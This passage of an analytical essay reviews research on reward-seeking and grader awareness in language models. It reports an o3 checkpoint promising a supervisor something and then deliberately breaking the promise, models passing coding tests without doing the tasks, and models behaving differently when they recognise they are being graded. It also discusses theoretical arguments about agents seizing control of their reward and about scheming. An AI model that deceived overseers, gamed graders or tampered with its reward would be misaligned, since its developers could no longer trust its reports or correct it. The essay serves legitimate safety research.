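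Siding with the grader over quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. In their documents, either the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to complete a coding task that required administrator rights. To get those rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task.

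| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

In one transcript selected by the researchers, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task got done. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest refusal. It then decided to make the promise and break it, describing this in its reasoning as explicit deception.

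The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about task completion didn't make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying, while the leadership's demand for honesty, in the other set of documents, had little effect. This is worrying for anyone who tests models, since a model may behave honestly in a test only because it thinks the test rewards honesty.

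### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two more models that it had trained with verifiable rewards on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass the tests without doing the tasks. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the use of comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three opposing parties. The shift rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

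The documents concerned coding style and never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. If training had taught only those tricks, it should not have made the models so much more sensitive to a grader's preferences about loops. The result fits Anthropic's finding that models which learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved in other settings. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which matches Redwood's independent impression that its training had a weaker effect on that model.

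### Seeking reward and wanting it

The percentages don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, because these checkpoints had no safety training. It's unclear how much safety training would help. A model that correctly guesses what its grader wants earns the same reward as one that shares its developer's aims, so training can't penalize the first. Højmark and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

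The evidence of a rise comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers adjusted their documents and settings extensively before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, the documents might just have failed to change its beliefs.

The researchers didn't broadly compare the altered models with the originals, so fine-tuning might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Beliefs instilled this way may also be shallow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to hack. However, shallow beliefs are a bigger problem for a low measurement of reward-seeking than for a high one, because a belief the model hardly held would tend to hide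 its reward-seeking and could not easily produce a difference of 78 points.

The measure's most important limit for the older picture is that it can't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from seeking it for another purpose. A model with some unrelated aim might seek its grader's approval so that its developers don't retrain it. It would change its behaviour to suit the grader, as would a model that valued approval for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

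A conditioned predictor might do so too, if it predicts an AI character that knows it is being graded. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a commenter suggested that reinforcement learning brings out a concept of graders the model learned in pretraining. Training tasks often have generic wording and obvious unit tests, which match what the model has read about such training.

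None of this shows that o3 was a reward maximizer in the strict sense. The late checkpoint chose between two obvious actions according to the grader's preference, but the experiment did not test whether it would search more widely for reward or try to seize control of the reward. Even so, a base model's training gives it no reason to favour its grader over its developer, and o3 favoured the grader more as its reinforcement learning went on.

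### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Developers have found related behaviour in models they later released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls a growing tendency to speculate about graders the most concerning trend in that model's training. An early version, for example, had to add a post to a business's social media scheduler. Nothing mentioned a grader, but the model listed what one might check.

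Anthropic saw no clear examples of such reasoning in the final model, which also misled users about its work less often than earlier models had. During training, however, the model's internal activity showed signs of unwritten reasoning about graders in some episodes, around 5% by Højmark and colleagues' estimate.

These reassurances depend on the quality of the tests behind them. Anthropic asked another of its models to review a draft of the assessment, and that model pointed out that no test looked specifically for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

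Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, goes further. It relies mainly on natural language autoencoders, which turn a network's internal activity into short written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Because the descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic checked them against a simpler method that looks for particular directions in the activity. The version of the model it studied differed in important ways from the released one.

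Most of the awareness was passive recognition that a grader existed. In some cases, the model seemed to choose its actions to suit the grader. These were almost all coding tasks whose graders Anthropic had classed as at high risk of exploitation. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training, and the model rarely mentioned either in its written reasoning.

Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals associated with graders. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, to advertise its own good conduct and to announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward on these tasks also fell. So awareness of the grader was causing some of the behaviour that earned reward, and was not merely correlated with it. But the suppression mostly changed the model's style, and the content of its solutions seemed largely unchanged.

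The awareness was also much lower when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. That suggests a model can behave differently in training and in use partly because it recognizes which one it is in. This recognition can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting the training tasks to look more like real work reduced the same habits of style but lowered the measured awareness only modestly.

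Anthropic did not see these results as a cause for concern about the model's alignment, though it had not directly tested whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its instructions. It noted that one could test this by strengthening the signals instead of suppressing them. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes such an experiment, and its title gives the result. The researchers found no significant difference in performance on 100 programming tasks between steering the model towards the idea of automated grading and steering it away.

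## The early predictions, checked one by one

The reward-maximizer picture came with four predictions: that general ability would come through reward, that machines would act on a goal exactly as written, that training would leave them with one fixed goal, and that a capable agent would take control of its reward. The o3 results bear most directly on the last of these. Language models cast doubt on all four, to different degrees.

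### Agents would take control of their reward

Ring and Orseau argued for this prediction in 2011 by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach its sensors. The reward is one of those observations, so an agent that maximizes reward can set it permanently to 1, the highest possible value.

The agent may not be sure that it has such a box. Let *p* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r* the average reward it would get if it had one and left it alone. Using the box is then worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), because reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

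*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

Doing well at the intended task delays the agent's switch but doesn't prevent it. If honest work earns 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box. If it earns 0.9, the agent switches by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. Because the box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent can lose reward only if something changes that code. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximizing agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

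An agent that tries to predict its observations would also use the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau's predictor would do this because it chooses actions that will make its later predictions correct. Language models are also trained to predict, but pretraining on fixed text never favours such a choice.

Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about an agent that has to learn what its reward stands for. If an operator sends a large reward whenever the world is in a satisfactory state, the agent can conclude that its goal is either that state or the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second interpretation, so the agent has a reason to interfere with the reward.

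In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counted six assumptions behind this argument. If they hold, a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. One is that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do. Another is that it can beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win. A third is that it has no strong bias towards the interpretation its designers intended.

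Language models cast doubt on that last requirement. A base model is trained on a lot of text about what people want before it receives any reward, so it doesn't have to work out what the rewards stand for from the rewards alone.

In 2024, Alex Turner, a researcher who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, objected more broadly to Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically involves building a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner called the claim false because, in modern algorithms, the reward controls how strongly training updates the network. He also said that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to produce an artificial system that deliberately sought reward. Bostrom had concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising, but Turner counted it among the best tools for making AI systems behave well.

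A commenter on Cohen's essay accepted that an advanced agent would think of interfering with its reward but doubted that it would want to. The commenter gave the example of a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but may still refuse them, because taking them would replace the monk's current goals.

The defenders had anticipated part of this, since the 2022 paper discussed imitation learning as a possible way out and explained concerns about it. Three years later, Cohen and colleagues proved that keeping an advanced agent close to an imitator may not restrain it. Turner's claim that no system deliberately seeks reward is also harder to maintain after Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more often as its reinforcement learning went on.

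This prediction is best described as postponed. It concerned agents that plan far ahead to get reward, and the language models of 2020 to 2024 showed little sign of doing this. o3 came closer, but picking the action that a grader prefers still falls far short of seizing control of the grader.

### General ability would come through reward

*Reward is enough*, published in 2021, a year after GPT-3, conjectured that maximizing reward is enough for general intelligence. GPT-3's success without reward suggests that Silver and colleagues underestimated how much a system could learn from modelling text. It doesn't refute their conjecture, because maximizing reward could also work.

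A rough calculation suggests why prediction succeeded before reward training did. A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would have only failures to learn from. In Go, by contrast, two random players still finish their game and one of them wins, so AlphaZero could start from random play and learn from reward immediately. A system that has to write proofs or programs needs some other way to reach its first success, and pretraining provides one.

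Silver and Sutton returned to the theme in a 2025 essay on what they called the era of experience. They argued that progress from human data was slowing and that agents would come to learn mainly from their own experience. This fits later events better than the 2021 paper's doubts about text, since developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning. But language models trained this way still start from pretraining, and they still learn nothing from problems on which every attempt fails.

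The prediction has not held up as a forecast of where general ability would first come from. The 2025 version is a different claim, about what drives progress after pretraining, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

### Machines would act on the goal as written

The best-known illustration of this worry is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes specified outcomes more likely by resetting time when they don't occur. A man wants to use it to get his mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

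Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new restriction still allows other disasters, and Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".

In 2023, Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asked whether GPT-4 had weakened this argument. Barnett's target was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization where Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger worked. Barnett separated three things that an AI might do:

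- understand what people value
- judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, in a form that people can consult
- care about those values and act to promote them

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard to write down a usable function for judging outcomes, not that it had expected AI to fail at understanding people. GPT-4 already came close to being such a function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. By contrast, a system that only understood human values might lie or stay silent when asked.

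Barnett's historical evidence included a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed a scene from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like this.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that predicting human judgments had never been the hard part. He said that the complexity of human values mattered because all of it would have to get into the AI's goals, and that better prediction would help with that only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In 2024, he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same argument and pointing out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

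Bensinger also denied that MIRI had treated understanding as the obstacle, and asked what a model's answers add when an AI could already consult a person. Other participants replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

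Another commenter thought both sides should compare goals with one another. Suppose that, given what an AI knows about the world, it takes 30 bits to specify what people want and 20 to specify some unwanted goal. If training favours short specifications and each extra bit halves a goal's chance, the unwanted goal starts out about 1,000 times as likely. Better knowledge of the world might reduce the two lengths to 15 bits and 5. Both goals would then be much easier to specify, but the unwanted one would still start out about 1,000 times as likely.

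The example shows why understanding doesn't guarantee caring, though its numbers are invented and real training also supplies evidence about which goal is wanted. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to expect that understanding helps. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so those concepts are available when later training shapes what the model does. Natural selection, by contrast, could not point early humans towards spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

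Both sides have some support in the historical record. Soares's broom example suggests that a literal reading of instructions was part of the worry. But a MIRI paper from the same period had already said that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

Barnett's case rests on behaviour as well as understanding, since language models usually do what their users mean. In a later restatement under the 2023 post, Barnett argued that the old thought experiments about AI systems rigidly following flawed goals were a poor match for this behaviour. That is right about ordinary instructions, but the behaviour is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could get away with something else.

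The literal genie has a closer modern counterpart in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. More recently, models have passed coding tests without doing the task. A language model can understand what a user wants, yet training still strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly.

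The prediction has therefore been restated. Developers have to worry that they have rewarded something other than what they wanted and that the model will learn to pursue it, but they have little reason now to fear that it will misread a plain request.

### Training would leave one fixed goal

The simulator account made this prediction look wrong for base models, which write characters with opposite aims depending on the prompt. The debate then turned to whether later training could still produce a model that pursued a hidden goal everywhere.

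In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% for one version of this outcome, which he called scheming. A scheming model does well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. His estimate assumes that the model is somewhat above human level, coherently goal-directed and aware of its own situation, and that developers trained it by pretraining and RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks.

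One of Carlsmith's main reasons was a counting argument. A model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward honestly, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were much less worried, and their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% (reported in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). About three months later, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued that the reasoning behind counting arguments for AI doom would also prove that neural networks can't generalize.

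Their example was a network that learned addition from 992 solved four-digit problems and could then add numbers it had never seen. There are 100 million such problems, and a function that gets all 992 right could give any answer to the rest. Ordinary addition is therefore only one of about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit the training data. Counting those functions would lead us to expect the network to memorize the examples and fail on everything else.

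Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data but fail on other data, and these networks often lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Training therefore doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a network stores a goal in one place, separate from the machinery that pursues it. In their view, a network learns many habits that different contexts activate, and a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit internal target might not govern the whole system. Suppose a hospital's planning program has a language model propose many surgical plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program searched through enormously many plans, it would probably find one that exploited the classifier's errors, such as endlessly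 cleaning the operating room, but it would not necessarily plot to blackmail the hospital. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Turner agreed about the counting argument in 2024. Repairing it would require estimating how many settings of a network's weights produce a schemer, which is much harder than counting functions. Turner explicitly limited this criticism to larger models with pretraining and light RLHF, excluding models that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Turner still worried about people turning language models into agents and giving them large projects.

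Byrnes answered the addition example in a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that a sensible counting argument gives more weight to simple possibilities, and addition is much simpler than a table of unrelated answers. Weighted counting therefore predicts that networks will learn to add. It may also predict a badly chosen goal, since "pursue some goal or other" takes less to specify than "be helpful".

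Another commenter pointed to a video game experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in just a few percent of training levels fixed this, even though countless strange goals were also consistent with the new levels. Byrnes's reply applies to more capable systems, because a program that understood its situation and had a different goal could still fetch the coin in every training level, however varied the levels were.

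The addition example works against counting arguments that treat all functions as equally likely, but Byrnes is right that it doesn't apply to the weighted version. That version has a different problem, because nobody knows precisely which goals are simple for a neural network. The view that goals are only summaries of behaviour doesn't settle the question either, since Belrose and Pope accept that two different goals must lead to different behaviour in some possible situation. The can-seeking and counter-seeking robots behave differently only once the gripper can push the counter, and people who worry about scheming are worried about that kind of situation.

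Defenders of the older view have restated it for models trained by pretraining and RLHF. Ngo and colleagues say that a network plans towards a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently chooses actions that lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They don't assume that the goal is written in the network. They expect training on long tasks to encourage such planning because it uses limited data efficiently. They also warn that punishing visible misbehaviour rewards misbehaviour that is harder to see. Yudkowsky and Soares still maintain that current methods would give powerful AI systems preferences very unlike human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory.

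The prediction no longer works as a general description of what training produces. Prompts change what base models aim at, and even after heavy reinforcement learning, a model's attention to its grader can vary between settings. Carlsmith's narrower, conditional claim remains. It assumes a coherent goal, whereas in the older picture, training would produce one by default. Few language models have clearly met his conditions, so the evidence from them so far neither confirms nor rules out a figure like 25%.

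### Byrnes on systems built around reinforcement learning

Byrnes accepts much of what the optimists say about language models but denies that we can learn much from it about the most powerful future systems. He expects developers to build those systems around reinforcement learning. Such a system would learn a model of the world and train a second network to estimate how much reward each situation will lead to. A planner would use both to choose actions, and all the parts would keep learning after release.

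In that design, predicted reward helps to choose every action, so the older picture would again describe how the system works. The reasons for thinking that language models are different would mostly not apply, because developers would not need to start from human text and an estimate of value would guide the system's plans in every setting. The developers would also have to write a reward function, which Byrnes expects to receive less effort than the learning methods.

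Belrose and Pope argue that reinforcement learning is itself a kind of imitation, in which a system copies its attempts that scored better than expected and avoids those that scored worse. This is a fair description of a single update, but over a long run the system is copying its own attempts, and reward determines which ones it copies. AlphaZero imitated its own successful play in this sense and developed a style that no person had taught it.

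Byrnes is talking about systems other than language models, so evidence from language models can't refute or support his position. His forecast depends on developers abandoning a method that has continued to work, and the leading systems of 2026 are still pretrained language models. But developers have added so much reinforcement learning to them that some of what Byrnes expected from a new design may come from the existing one.

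### The nine cases compared

The strength of each case as evidence about the early predictions depends largely on where reward enters the system and what, if anything, keeps the system close to its original data.

| Case | Where reward enters | What holds the system near its data | Prediction it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nowhere | Its only training task is to predict the data | General ability through reward |
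| The simulator account | Nowhere in a base model; in an assistant, later training favours one character | Prediction of text, with the prompt setting the scene | One fixed goal |
| InstructGPT | A reward model scores each answer | Brief training, a KL penalty and some added pretraining text | General ability through reward |
| The Bayesian proof | As evidence that reweights the starting model's answers | A KL penalty, whose hold depends on β | Control of reward |
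| The limits of the KL penalty | As a score that the policy raises, sometimes through errors | A KL limit, which rare errors or an imperfect imitator can defeat | Control of reward |
| Decision Transformer | As an input that requests a total | Prediction of recorded actions | Control of reward |
| Text labelled by reward | As tags on good and bad passages | Prediction of the tagged text | The goal as written, since the model also learns the scorer's mistakes |
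| The conditioning hypothesis | As evidence about who is writing | Possibly a KL penalty or added pretraining text, with no guarantee | One fixed goal |
| o3 | As grades during long reinforcement learning | Its pretrained starting point; OpenAI has not said whether it used a KL penalty | Control of reward |
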